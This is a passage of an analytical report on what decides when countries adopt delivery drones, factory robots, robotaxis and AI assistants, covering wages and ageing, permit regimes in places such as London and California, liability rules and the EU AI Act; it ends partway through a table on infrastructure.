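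A retrospective study also relies on old records, and unless it compares hospitals that had drones with similar ones that did not, its estimate includes the effects of other improvements in maternity care over the same years. A reduction of about half is the more cautious figure, and even that could be too high.

The evidence from Ghana is less direct. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* describes a simulation, based partly on real data, in which the government paid about $107 per year of healthy life gained. In a survey of Ghanaian health staff, 66.9 percent said emergency response had become faster. Neither study measured patient survival.

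### The American rule

American companies reached large volumes without the general rule that Bezos had been waiting for. Under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for small commercial drones, an operator must keep the drone in sight or obtain a waiver. The FAA began granting delivery companies broader exemptions to fly beyond visual line of sight in 2023, and it has certified seven drone carriers, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). The million deliveries in Texas were made under these individual approvals.

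Part 108, the proposed rule to replace case-by-case approval of flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), is not final, so it has not changed anything yet. Congress told the FAA in 2024 to write it. The agency missed its first deadline, published a proposal on 7 August 2025 and then had 16 months to finish. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline.

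Under the proposal, a company would show once that its drones and procedures meet safety standards, and could then fly over a wide range of places without seeking approval again. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company. Requirements would be stricter for flights over more people.

Much of the dispute is about whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. The FAA proposed that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position should sometimes yield to drones, but not near airports or over the most crowded areas. Some drone makers want more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. Private pilots' organisations reply that many old planes can't reasonably be fitted with them, and that drones, as the newcomers, should do the avoiding. CSIS objects to using population density to decide which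 drones must be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. Density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, but low-flying planes may be common over empty farmland. Rwanda could start without settling this because it had so few planes.

Part 108 would probably help smaller companies most, since Zipline and Wing already have their approvals. It is less clear that the rule would speed up delivery overall. Japan already has a legal route for BVLOS flights over populated areas, and Colombia set conditions for BVLOS flights in 2023, but neither country has a national delivery network.

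### Who pays for the next countries

In November 2025 the US State Department announced 150 million dollars for Zipline to expand in Africa, aiming to raise the number of health facilities it serves from 5,000 to 15,000. Rwanda signed the first agreement in February 2026, which adds a third base in the west and a service within Kigali. Sequoia Capital values the partnership at 550 million dollars. The other 400 million is probably the fees that African governments are expected to pay for deliveries, so countries still need money of their own. Which countries come next will depend on their budgets as well as their roads, and on American funding decisions, which no readiness index includes.

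### Armed drones

Suppliers also shaped the spread of military drones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019 in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022). Non-democracies became more likely than democracies to do so after China began exporting armed drones around 2011. The United States had limited its own sales mostly to close allies, so China's entry opened the market to governments that Washington would have refused. A forecast based on each country's wealth or technical skill would have missed this shift, because it came from a change in who was willing to sell.

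## Do high wages bring automation sooner?

Firms tend to automate sooner where workers are expensive or hard to find. The best evidence comes from factory robots, which dozens of countries have used for decades. But wages leave much of the difference between countries unexplained. South Korea has more than twice as many robots per factory worker as Germany, even though labour costs more in Germany. Wages probably predict which countries will end up with large robotaxi fleets better than they predict which will have the first paid ride.

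### When a robotaxi pays for itself

A machine pays when it costs less than the labour it replaces. The buyer pays for the machine at the start but would pay wages every year, so the comparison has to turn the purchase price into a yearly cost. For a robotaxi, the rule is:

yearly driver cost saved > (extra vehicle cost × annuity factor) + yearly supervision and upkeep

The extra vehicle cost is the difference in price between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi. Supervision and upkeep covers additional maintenance and the staff who monitor the cars from a control centre. The annuity factor converts the purchase price into equal yearly payments, including interest:

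annuity factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the vehicle lasts. At 10 percent over five years, the factor is 0.264.

As an illustration, suppose a robotaxi costs $40,000 more than an ordinary taxi, which comes to about $10,600 a year, and needs another $10,000 a year for supervision and upkeep. It would then save money wherever a driver costs more than about $20,600 a year. Cheaper hardware would lower that threshold.

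| Extra vehicle cost | Yearly payment | Driver cost above which the robotaxi pays |
|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $18,500 | $28,500 |
| $40,000 | $10,600 | $20,600 |
| $15,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |

In a country where a driver costs $16,000 a year, only the cheapest of these robotaxis would cost less than a driver. Supervision and upkeep are its main expense, and halving them would save more than getting the extra hardware for free.

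A robotaxi that runs two shifts a day replaces two drivers. If its other costs stayed the same, the $40,000 version would save money wherever each driver cost more than about $10,300. Interest rates, which are often higher in poorer countries, have a smaller effect than working hours. A 20 percent rate would raise the threshold for one driver from $20,600 to about $23,400.

Robotaxi hardware costs have fallen substantially. According to the IEA, Waymo's Jaguar robotaxi, which used 40 sensors, cost more than $100,000. Waymo has since cut this to about $70,000 with fewer sensors and cheaper cars. Baidu announced in 2025 that its RT6 cost less than $30,000 to make, helped by a steep fall in the price of lidar (laser sensors) in China. If an ordinary taxi costs $30,000, Waymo has moved from roughly the first row of the table to the second. Baidu may be near the third row or below it, although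 its manufacturing cost excludes profit and software development.

The driver accounts for more than half the cost of a standard taxi service, so a robotaxi company can save a lot by removing the driver. But the IEA reports that robotaxi rides are still more expensive than ordinary ride-hailing in both the United States and China. This suggests that companies are launching before the savings cover their costs because they expect hardware and supervision to get cheaper. A company can do this wherever it has engineers, permits and enough money to absorb the losses. That helps explain why China has paid driverless taxis while Norway, where drivers cost far more, has no known ones.

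Wages may predict deployment better for trucks than for taxis. The IEA considers the business case for driverless freight clearer than for driverless taxis, partly because a driverless truck doesn't need rest breaks, and especially where wages are high or drivers are scarce.

### Ageing workforces and factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, measures robot density as the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea led in 2025 with 1,066, followed by Singapore with 873, Germany with 469 and Japan with 452, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. The United States had 323, China 193 and Mexico 64, and the world average was 152. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) puts Sweden fifth with 392 and Finland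 at 183.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, used IFR data to test whether a shortage of workers leads firms to automate. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when:

W / A > P

A firm saves money by automating a task when renting a machine costs less than paying a worker to do the same amount of work. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and does twice as much as a machine. The firm pays the worker $15 for what a machine does in an hour, so it would rent the machine at $12 an hour but not at $18. Middle-aged and younger workers do most of the manual work in factories. As they become scarce relative to older workers, their wages rise and machines become worth using for more tasks.

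The study covers 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They looked ahead to 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to think about the workers it will be able to hire later. They controlled for region, income, population, schooling and the age structure in 1990.

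Countries that were ageing faster added more robots. In the main estimate, a country whose ratio of older to middle-aged workers rose by an extra 0.2, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, added 0.15 more robots per thousand industrial workers each year. Over the whole period that comes to three robots per thousand, half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries. Giving more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors raises that share to about 80 percent. Ageing by itself accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

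Some of the link between ageing and robot adoption could run the other way, since a country with growing industries might attract young migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which are unlikely to depend on robots that firms bought decades later. The estimate barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.78. They also found that ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993. This supports their explanation, because firms should respond to their current and expected workforce, whereas a lasting national trait that produced both ageing and robots would probably have linked the earlier ageing to robot adoption too.

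This predictor appeals to forecasters because birth rates are available decades in advance. Somebody in 1993 could have used them to predict that Germany would add robots faster than the United States. The study leaves out Japan and Russia, where the definition of a robot in the statistics had changed, and oil states such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which have few robots and whose age structure depends heavily on immigration.

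Acemoglu and Restrepo also cite Lewis, who found that factories in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s adopted more automation. Clemens and colleagues found that American farms bought mechanical harvesters after the government stopped admitting temporary Mexican workers. The Emirates have a high income, but they can recruit taxi drivers abroad, so by the same logic they should have had little reason to automate taxis early. Their early robotaxis count against the wage argument.

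### Robots and wages compared

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has tried to calculate how many robots each country would have if only wages mattered. ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018) estimates how quickly a $250,000 robot system, running two shifts a day, would pay for itself at each country's factory wages. The calculation amounts to:

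expected density = world average density × (average payback time / country's payback time)

A South Korean factory worker cost $45,960 a year, so the robot system would pay for itself in 15 months, 41% of the average time. The world average in 2017 was 85 robots per 10,000 workers, which gives South Korea an expected density of about 210 (85 ÷ 0.41), but it had 710.

The table shows eight of the 27 countries, with expected densities worked out from ITIF's percentages. Thailand's actual density comes from MIT Technology Review.

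| Country | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2017 | Expected from wages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 710 | 210 | +239% |
| Germany | 322 | 390 | −18% |
| Japan | 308 | 240 | +27% |
| Sweden | 240 | 390 | −39% |
| United States | 200 | 390 | −49% |
| Thailand | 48 | 20 | +159% |
| Russia | 4 | 30 | −88% |
| India | 3 | 10 | −66% |

Wages correctly separate the five rich countries from the three poorer ones, but they are a poor predictor of the order among the rich countries. South Korea had the lowest wages of the five and by far the most robots. German, Swedish and American factories had similar incentives to automate, yet Germany had 60 percent more robots per worker than the United States. Switzerland, which isn't in the table, was 84 percent below its expected level of robot use.

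Part of the mismatch comes from ITIF's formula, which assumes, without basing this on data, that halving the payback time doubles the number of robots. Under the break-even rule, firms buy no robots for a task until wages pass a threshold. India's tiny number is then unsurprising, since few of its factories would be above the threshold. ITIF also uses the same system price everywhere, so a country with cheaper robots would appear to have more robots than its wages predict.

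A country's industries matter too. According to ITIF, the car industry accounts for 30 to 60 percent of robot adoption, depending on the country. South Korea's large car and electronics industries are its main robot buyers. ITIF notes that France, Sweden and the United States also have substantial car industries but still fall short. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing predicted robot adoption within the same industry as well, so the industrial mix can't be the whole explanation.

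Tax policy may also explain why South Korea and Singapore have far more robots than expected for their wages. South Korea gives a tax credit for new equipment, and Singapore lets firms write off robots in the first year. But ITIF says it isn't clear why these countries are ahead.

### Is China an exception?

China looked like the most extreme exception until the IFR revised its statistics. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) estimated that China's robot use in 2021 was about eight times the expected level, compared with 4.8 times for South Korea and 0.7 times for the United States. It used the IFR's figure for China at the time, 322 robots per 10,000 workers. The IFR reported 470 for 2023, which placed China third in the world, according to China Services Info's *China emerges as global frontrunner in industrial robot density*.

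The IFR then adopted new employment data from China's statistics office, which counted far more factory workers. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* ranks China 22nd for 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers. The growth rates published with the revised figures imply a density of about 78 in 2020 and 142 in 2023, so the 2021 figure was probably nearer 100 than 322. At a density of 100, China would have had roughly two and a half times as many robots as its wages predicted. The multiple may be somewhat higher, because the revision also lowers the world average in ITIF's formula.

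In 2018, ITIF predicted that China would overtake South Korea on the wage-adjusted measure by 2026 if both kept growing at the same pace. Its 2023 update seemed to show that this had happened five years early, but on the revised figures it probably hadn't happened by 2021. The IFR may have revised South Korea's figures too. It reported 1,220 for 2024 and 1,066 for 2025, and a revision seems more likely than a sudden loss of robots.

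Even after the revision, China has more robots per worker than Finland, a much richer country. The size of Chinese manufacturing accounts for China's totals. For example, 354,000 robots were installed there in 2025, 59 percent of the world's new ones, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But size doesn't directly explain robot density, which is already measured per worker. Size could even lower density because, as the IFR notes, a large country needs robots in its rural regions as well as its industrial centres.

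Size may help indirectly by supporting domestic robot makers, which supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025. If these makers charge less than foreign companies, robots are profitable at lower wages there, just as Baidu's cheaper car could be profitable where Waymo's would not.

ITIF gives most of the credit to subsidies. Guangdong province announced plans to spend 943 billion yuan, about $135 billion, to help firms replace workers with machines, and Anhui province announced another $86 billion for industrial upgrading, including robots. ITIF doubts these figures, and Boston Consulting Group estimated the subsidies at around $6 billion.

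The subsidy per robot depends heavily on which estimate is used. Spread over the 2 million robots in Chinese factories in 2024, $6 billion in subsidies is $3,000 each, which is small beside ITIF's $250,000 for a system. Guangdong's plan alone, spread over the same robots, would be about $67,000 each. These comparisons are rough because the subsidies and the robots date from different years. ITIF also suspects that some firms exaggerated their purchases to claim money, though it thinks most of the reported robots are real.

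The IFR's president also credits government strategy. Both organisations have reasons to favour that explanation, since the IFR represents robot makers and ITIF wants a tax credit for American manufacturers. Subsidies probably sped up adoption in China, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

Expected labour shortages may also matter. The IFR predicts that they will keep driving Chinese demand for robots. A firm that expects wages to rise quickly over a robot's 12-year life has a reason to buy one before current wages justify it. ITIF's comparison uses only current wages, so it would count such a firm as automating too early.

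### Does the rule hold for AI software?

AI software costs nearly the same everywhere and needs no vehicle or depot, so a buyer only has to compare its price with the value of the time it saves. ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year. It pays for itself if it saves eight hours a year for a worker who costs $30 an hour, but it has to save 160 hours, or 8 percent of a 2,000-hour working year, for one who costs $1.50 an hour. High wages therefore still encourage people to pay for AI, though a free version is worth using at any wage if it saves time.

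Wages could matter more for AI agents, because firms may use them to replace labour directly. Suppose an agent can do an hour's work for $5, and a person then needs 15 minutes to check the result. The agent saves money wherever an hour of labour costs more than about $6.70, because $5 plus a quarter of the hourly wage is then less than the full wage. If the agent's price fell to 50 cents, the threshold would drop to about 67 cents. A cut in software prices takes effect in every country at once, whereas companies still have to roll out cheaper robotaxis city by city.

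There is little evidence on this question. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing had no effect on the adoption of computers, which they think mostly make workers more productive without replacing them. AI assistants may be similar, in which case labour shortages would not predict well who uses them. Agents that take over whole tasks may be more like robots.

The country figures on AI assistants can't show whether high wages bring automation sooner, because high-wage countries also tend to have a larger share of white-collar workers and better internet access. A better test would compare people in the same occupation, with similar computers and internet connections, in countries where their pay differs.

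## How much do permits and liability rules decide?

A permit determines when a driverless service may start, but it doesn't make any company start one. Germany legalised Level 4 driving in 2021 and five years later still had no known robotaxi service running without a driver. In London in 2026, a company was eager to launch but had no permit. Permits therefore matter most where a company is ready and wants to launch. Liability rules affect who pays after a crash, but so far services have not launched sooner in countries with clear liability rules than in those with less clear ones.

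### Who gives permission

Regulators have to decide whether a car can drive itself safely, whether the company can run a passenger service, and which streets it may use. In some places one office makes all these decisions, and in others several offices divide them.

| Place | Who approves the vehicle or its operator | Who approves the paid service | The city's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | State Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Public Utilities Commission | No veto |
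| Texas | State DMV | No separate robotaxi permit | State law bars city rules |
| Wuhan | City authorities, under national guidelines | City authorities | Decides |
| Dubai | RTA, the transport authority | RTA | Decides |
| Germany | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Passenger transport licensing authority | Depends on the state |
| London | Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) | Transport for London (TfL) can refuse |

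California's permit process for autonomous cars has the most steps in the United States. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment. A California State Assembly committee paper lists 36 companies with a permit to test with a safety driver and six that have received one to test without, while only Waymo can deploy driverless cars. Charging passengers requires a separate permit. When the DMV extended Waymo's area as far as the Mexican border, the company still lacked permission to carry paying passengers there, according to heise's *Autonomous Cars*.

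Texas required much less of driverless car companies. A 2017 law stopped cities from making their own rules for the cars, and Waymo opened in Austin in 2025 without a special state permit. Legislators have since added a state authorisation requirement.

Chinese cities let companies remove safety staff from driverless cars in stages. In Beijing, the safety operator moved from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car. In Dubai, operators deal with one agency, the Roads and Transport Authority, which both plans the city's transport and licenses driverless vehicles. It also has a target to meet, since the government wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030. Abu Dhabi was not especially quick, however. WeRide obtained a licence covering all of the United Arab Emirates in July 2023 and removed its safety staff in Abu Dhabi 28 months later.

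Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026), in the BCG article *Here at Last*, estimate that approval for a service without a safety driver can take about two years. They say approval is typically faster in China than in Europe or North America, and they expect Europe to deploy more slowly, partly because authority there is more fragmented. The process took longer for pioneers such as Waymo, which got California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Waymo spent some of those nearly five years improving its technology, so a regulator would need less time than that.

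Faster approval brings a launch forward only if approval is the slowest step. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that setting up charging, parking and staff takes up to two years in the United States and 18 months in China, and that companies can do some steps at the same time. If approval and building a depot each take 24 months and run in parallel, halving the approval time saves nothing, because the depot still takes 24 months. If approval takes 36 months, cutting it to 24 saves a year. If approval takes 24 months but a company won't pay for a depot until it has a permit, the two steps take 48 months, so unpredictable approval can delay a launch more than slow approval.

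### Germany had the law first

Germany's 2021 law let Level 4 vehicles drive on public roads in approved areas without anyone at the wheel. Few countries had a comparable law at the time. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the area, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely. A company that carries paying passengers also needs a passenger transport licence.

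Yet in August 2026 companies were still announcing plans for the European Union's first robotaxis, in Munich. Waymo planned to start there in 2027, after mapping the city with human-driven cars, according to Euronews.

A law permitting driverless cars can't lead to deployment until a company has a working car to launch there. In 2021 almost all the companies that had one were in the United States or China, and they were busy in their home markets. EU vehicle rules probably weren't the obstacle to a first launch. In 2022 the EU introduced approval for fully automated vehicles with a limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for each type, and a first service needs only a few dozen cars.

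A general law isn't always necessary for deployment. Waymo began in Arizona under the governor's executive orders, and American drone companies reached large volumes on individual approvals while Part 108 was unfinished. Ranking countries by the date of their driverless-car law would have put Germany ahead of the Emirates, but the Emirates had paid driverless rides first.

### London had the company first

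London is a better test of what a permit does, because Waymo wanted to launch there. Waymo (2025) said in October 2025 that it intended to offer driverless rides there in 2026, once it had permission. In January it was aiming for the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London* (2026). Waymo's own timetable called for commercial service to start in September, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*.

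Britain's permit scheme opened to applications in May 2026. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), lays out the steps:

1. The VCA checks whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. If it can, the car goes on an official list, which may cover only certain streets or weather.
2. The DVSA assesses the operator. DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* lists the evidence it wants, including plans for safety, incidents, accessibility and safeguarding. It also inspects the operation on site, and can do its work while the VCA does its own.
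3. The DVSA asks TfL for consent, and TfL has six weeks to answer yes or no. Silence counts as yes, and so does a refusal without written reasons. A refusal with reasons ends the application.

According to a transport official's letter, *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), the UK government kept the main permitting decision national because the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, wanted consistent safety standards and expertise. Testing automated vehicles without passengers needs no special permit, as long as a qualified person is ready to take control.

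Uber and Wayve avoided the new scheme by starting paid rides on 3 September 2026 in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, which legally need a human in the driver's seat. That driver remains legally responsible even while the software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service opened with 12 cars, while Uber's app has 45,000 other licensed drivers in London (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*).

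Waymo had no British permit by mid-September, and little had changed by the end of November. FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026) reports that on 21 October Transport for London said the Vehicle Certification Agency had listed no vehicle and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) had sent no request for consent. On 6 November the DVSA would not confirm whether it held an application from Waymo. In late November Waymo's website still said it was not offering commercial rides in Britain.

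Accounts differ on who caused the delay. The government had promised robotaxis by spring 2026, and anonymous sources blamed TfL in the *Financial Times* for not publishing its guidelines on consent. Kersley also found infighting at TfL, problems with the technology and a power struggle at City Hall. The order of the steps supports a broader explanation, because no company had completed the vehicle listing, which does not depend on TfL. The government also clarified in October that permits did not legally have to wait for TfL's guidelines.

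Missing guidelines could still hold an applicant back, because the law gives no specific right of appeal against a refusal and a company has good reason to find out what TfL wants before it applies. TfL's director of strategy said in July that it was not "in a rush" to publish them. According to Stonham (2026), *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*, TfL had warned in April that no current autonomous vehicle met TfL's licensing standards for paying passengers.

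Local politicians have not pushed TfL to hurry. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's transport committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads and asked the government to transfer the permit power to TfL. Mayor Sadiq Khan also wants more control and has raised the possibility of capping robotaxi numbers, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). In a June survey of 1,053 Londoners, 42 percent opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29 percent supported them.

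Waymo had enough cars and money to open in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of September, while its London launch was still delayed. London is harder to drive in, and Waymo's cars have to drive on the left there, so the comparison doesn't show that regulators caused the whole delay.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects paid driverless Waymo rides in London no earlier than mid-2027 and most plausibly in early 2028. That would be roughly 20 to 27 months after the first announcement, which is close to BCG's figure of two years and about twice as long as Waymo had planned. For a city with a new permit scheme, the usual approval time looks like a better basis for a forecast than the operator's target.

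### Regulators can take permission back

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

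The United States kept its early lead because Waymo was already operating in the same city. A country with a single operator could go from "early" to "late" after one crash. The Emirates have both WeRide and Baidu, which gives them some protection.

Regulators can also restrict a service without banning it. According to FutureSearch, Waymo paused freeway driving across the United States in November 2026 after the California DMV imposed a restriction. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave an emergency area when officials close it. A company whose cars stay inside may have its permit restricted or suspended.

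China reportedly paused new Level 4 licences after an outage hit robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026. Such a pause slows expansion but need not stop services that already have a licence, and it applies only in China. Baidu, which runs driverless cars in Wuhan, was serving Uber customers in Dubai by August. An incident is therefore likely to affect the country where it happens more than the operator's other markets, although Hagenmaier and colleagues warn that a single major incident can delay expansion for years.

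Britain's first permits for automated passenger services will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, though later ones can run for five years. The DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw a permit early. A company that must recover the cost of a depot may find 12 months too short to justify a large fleet, so such a scheme could lead to an early first service but slow growth after it.

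### When permits predict the order

Regulation was the best predictor of where mobile money succeeded, putting 88 percent of pairs in the right order. KPMG's regulation measure for driverless cars scored only 0.54. The difference probably comes from supply. By the time M-Pesa reached South Africa and India, phone companies could copy a working service cheaply, so the rules were often what stopped it. Only a few companies could run a robotaxi service in 2020, and they never approached most countries with welcoming rules.

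KPMG's measure also dealt mostly with testing. A more useful list for a forecaster would include only places where a company with a working self-driving car has applied for the last permit it needs. That list would be short and would give perhaps a year's warning.

### One crash under different liability rules

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg while its passenger is reading. Who owes the cyclist money depends on the kind of liability that applies.

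Under fault liability, the cyclist must show that somebody was careless. That is fairly easy when a human driver failed to look. With a driverless car, the cyclist would have to show that the company was careless, perhaps by sending out a car with a dirty sensor or ignoring earlier near misses at the same junction. Most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

Under strict liability, an injured cyclist only has to show that the car caused the injury. The party the law names, usually the vehicle's keeper or its insurer, pays even if it took all reasonable care.

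Under product liability, a cyclist hit by a car must show that the car or its software was defective and that the defect caused the crash. The maker then pays, even if no engineer was careless.

| Law | Who pays the cyclist first | What the cyclist must show |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The car's operation caused the injury |
| United Kingdom | The car's insurer | The car was driving itself and caused the accident |
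| Most US states | The operator or maker, often the same company | Carelessness or a defect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker | A defect that caused the injury, which a court may sometimes presume |

German road traffic law makes the keeper of any car strictly liable, whether or not a human is driving, so an injured cyclist does not need to know how the software works to claim compensation. For automated cars, the law doubles the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries from 5 million to 10 million euros. If the car was defective, the insurer that pays the cyclist can then try to recover the money from the maker.

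Britain reaches a similar result through insurance. A 2018 law makes the insurer liable when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement and assigns responsibility for safety. One organisation will be responsible for the self-driving system, and an operator will deal with problems during journeys in cars with nobody in charge inside. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. If one of Wayve's supervised cars hit the cyclist today, the licensed driver would still be legally responsible.

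In the United States, state law decides liability, and the cyclist would usually sue the operator and the maker for negligence and for a defective product. A jury may set the damages and can add punitive damages. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and can make a maker liable for a defect that arises from a later update. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This removes much of the cyclist's difficulty with the company's records. Waymo's planned Munich service would probably start under these rules, although cars placed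 on the market earlier would stay under the previous ones.

### Does liability delay launches?

The average cost of compensation looks too small to determine which countries deploy first. Suppose a robotaxi injures someone once every 500,000 rides and the average compensation is $200,000. If the company pays only when victims can prove fault, and they can in half of the cases, it pays an average of 20 cents a ride. Under strict liability it pays in every case, an average of 40 cents a ride. Strict liability therefore adds 20 cents to a fare of many dollars.

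Rare, very large awards are a bigger threat, particularly to small companies. Popa reports that Waymo has completed more than 20 million trips, so a $243 million award would come to about $12 per trip. For a company that had given 100,000 rides, it would be $2,430 per ride. Unpredictable liability therefore favours operators with rich parent companies. It might reduce the number of companies willing to enter a country more than it delays the first company's entry.

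The order in which countries have introduced driverless taxis gives little support to the idea that clear liability rules bring early deployment. Germany and Britain both had laws setting out whom crash victims could claim against before either had a driverless taxi service. The United States, where liability rules vary by state and courts occasionally award enormous damages, had one in 2020. But this is only a handful of countries, and the American lead in technology could easily hide a real effect of liability rules.

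McKinsey's latest survey of industry experts, *Where to next?*, also places liability below other obstacles. Respondents ranked high costs as clearly the biggest problem in developing automated driving, with uncertainty about product liability and regulation in the middle. The survey asked about development in general, so it cannot show why one country is ahead of another. The categories also overlap, since a company that expects to pay for its car's mistakes will spend more on testing before launch and may count that as a cost.

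### The retreat from Level 3

Level 3 driving systems are the strongest evidence that liability affects deployment. A driver using a Level 2 system is usually responsible for a crash, but at Level 3 much of the responsibility shifts to the maker while the system is on. Mercedes-Benz was among the first carmakers to sell a Level 3 system, but left it out of its latest models in early 2026.

The share of McKinsey's experts who expect the mass market for private cars to centre on Level 3 or higher fell from 52 percent in 2023 to 39 percent. Nearly half now expect it to centre on advanced Level 2 systems by 2035. A carmaker worried about liability would probably stay at Level 2, where it can sell most of the convenience and leave the driver responsible.

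But McKinsey suggests other reasons for the shift, including a lack of funding, high development and testing costs, and slow technical progress. Customers may also see little point in paying thousands for a system that works only on some roads and in some weather. The Tesla verdict shows that a maker can still be liable if it stays at Level 2.

Robotaxis are evidence against liability as the main explanation, because they leave the company with even more responsibility than Level 3 does and still expanded during the same years. Their business model may be the reason. A robotaxi company inspects its cars every day, chooses their streets and earns money from each ride to cover claims, whereas a carmaker sells the car once and then depends for a decade or more on an owner it can't supervise. Liability could therefore delay self-driving private cars while having little effect on taxis, so forecasts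 should treat the two as separate products.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of liability rules on when countries launch driverless cars. This would be difficult because countries rarely change liability law on its own. Germany and Britain, for example, both settled questions of responsibility and permission in the same legislation. Comparing American states offers the best chance, since the same company faces different rules under one federal government, but Waymo also chooses cities for their weather, streets and number of customers.

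Liability has reduced supply in other industries. In the 1980s several American vaccine makers stopped production as lawsuits mounted, and in 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Vaccine makers had thin profits and many customers, so a few cases could wipe out their earnings. Robotaxi companies may be less sensitive to liability for now, because they still lose money and have investors willing to wait.

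### The EU AI Act and AI software

Most countries don't require a permit for AI assistants, so regulation affects them mainly by making companies hesitate. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

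The best-known European delays came from other laws. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Google launched Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, 18 months after its American launch, partly because the Irish regulator had asked Meta to pause training on public posts. Apple blamed EU competition law when it held back its AI features in the EU in 2024.

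Those delays ranged from weeks to a year and a half, so European rules can change the order in which countries get a particular product. The AI Act can't have caused the 2023 delays, and there is no clear case of it postponing a major assistant since then. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for decisions, including regional restrictions, that they may have made for commercial reasons.

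The delays have not kept Europeans from using AI. Ireland and France, both subject to the Act, are well ahead of the United States in Microsoft's ranking. A delay to one assistant matters less when several others are available.

The Act could have more effect on systems that firms and governments use internally. A bank makes no announcement when it drops a plan for automated credit decisions or spends an extra year on paperwork. Comparing a multinational's offices inside and outside the EU would detect such delays better than comparing launch dates.

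## How much do infrastructure and data decide?

Infrastructure mostly works as a threshold. People without electricity or internet access can't use an AI assistant, but among countries where nearly everyone is online, access doesn't explain why some use AI more than others. Language coverage is also a threshold, and the strongest models have now passed it for the largest languages. Driving data and government data give a more lasting advantage, but mainly to the companies that hold them, and those companies can sell their products in other countries.

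### What an AI assistant needs

A person needs electricity, a device and an internet connection to use an AI assistant. The internet use figures below are ITU data cited in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026). The other figures come from *World Development Report 2026* (World Bank, 2026).

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
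| People with electricity, 2023 | Less than half | Nearly everyone |
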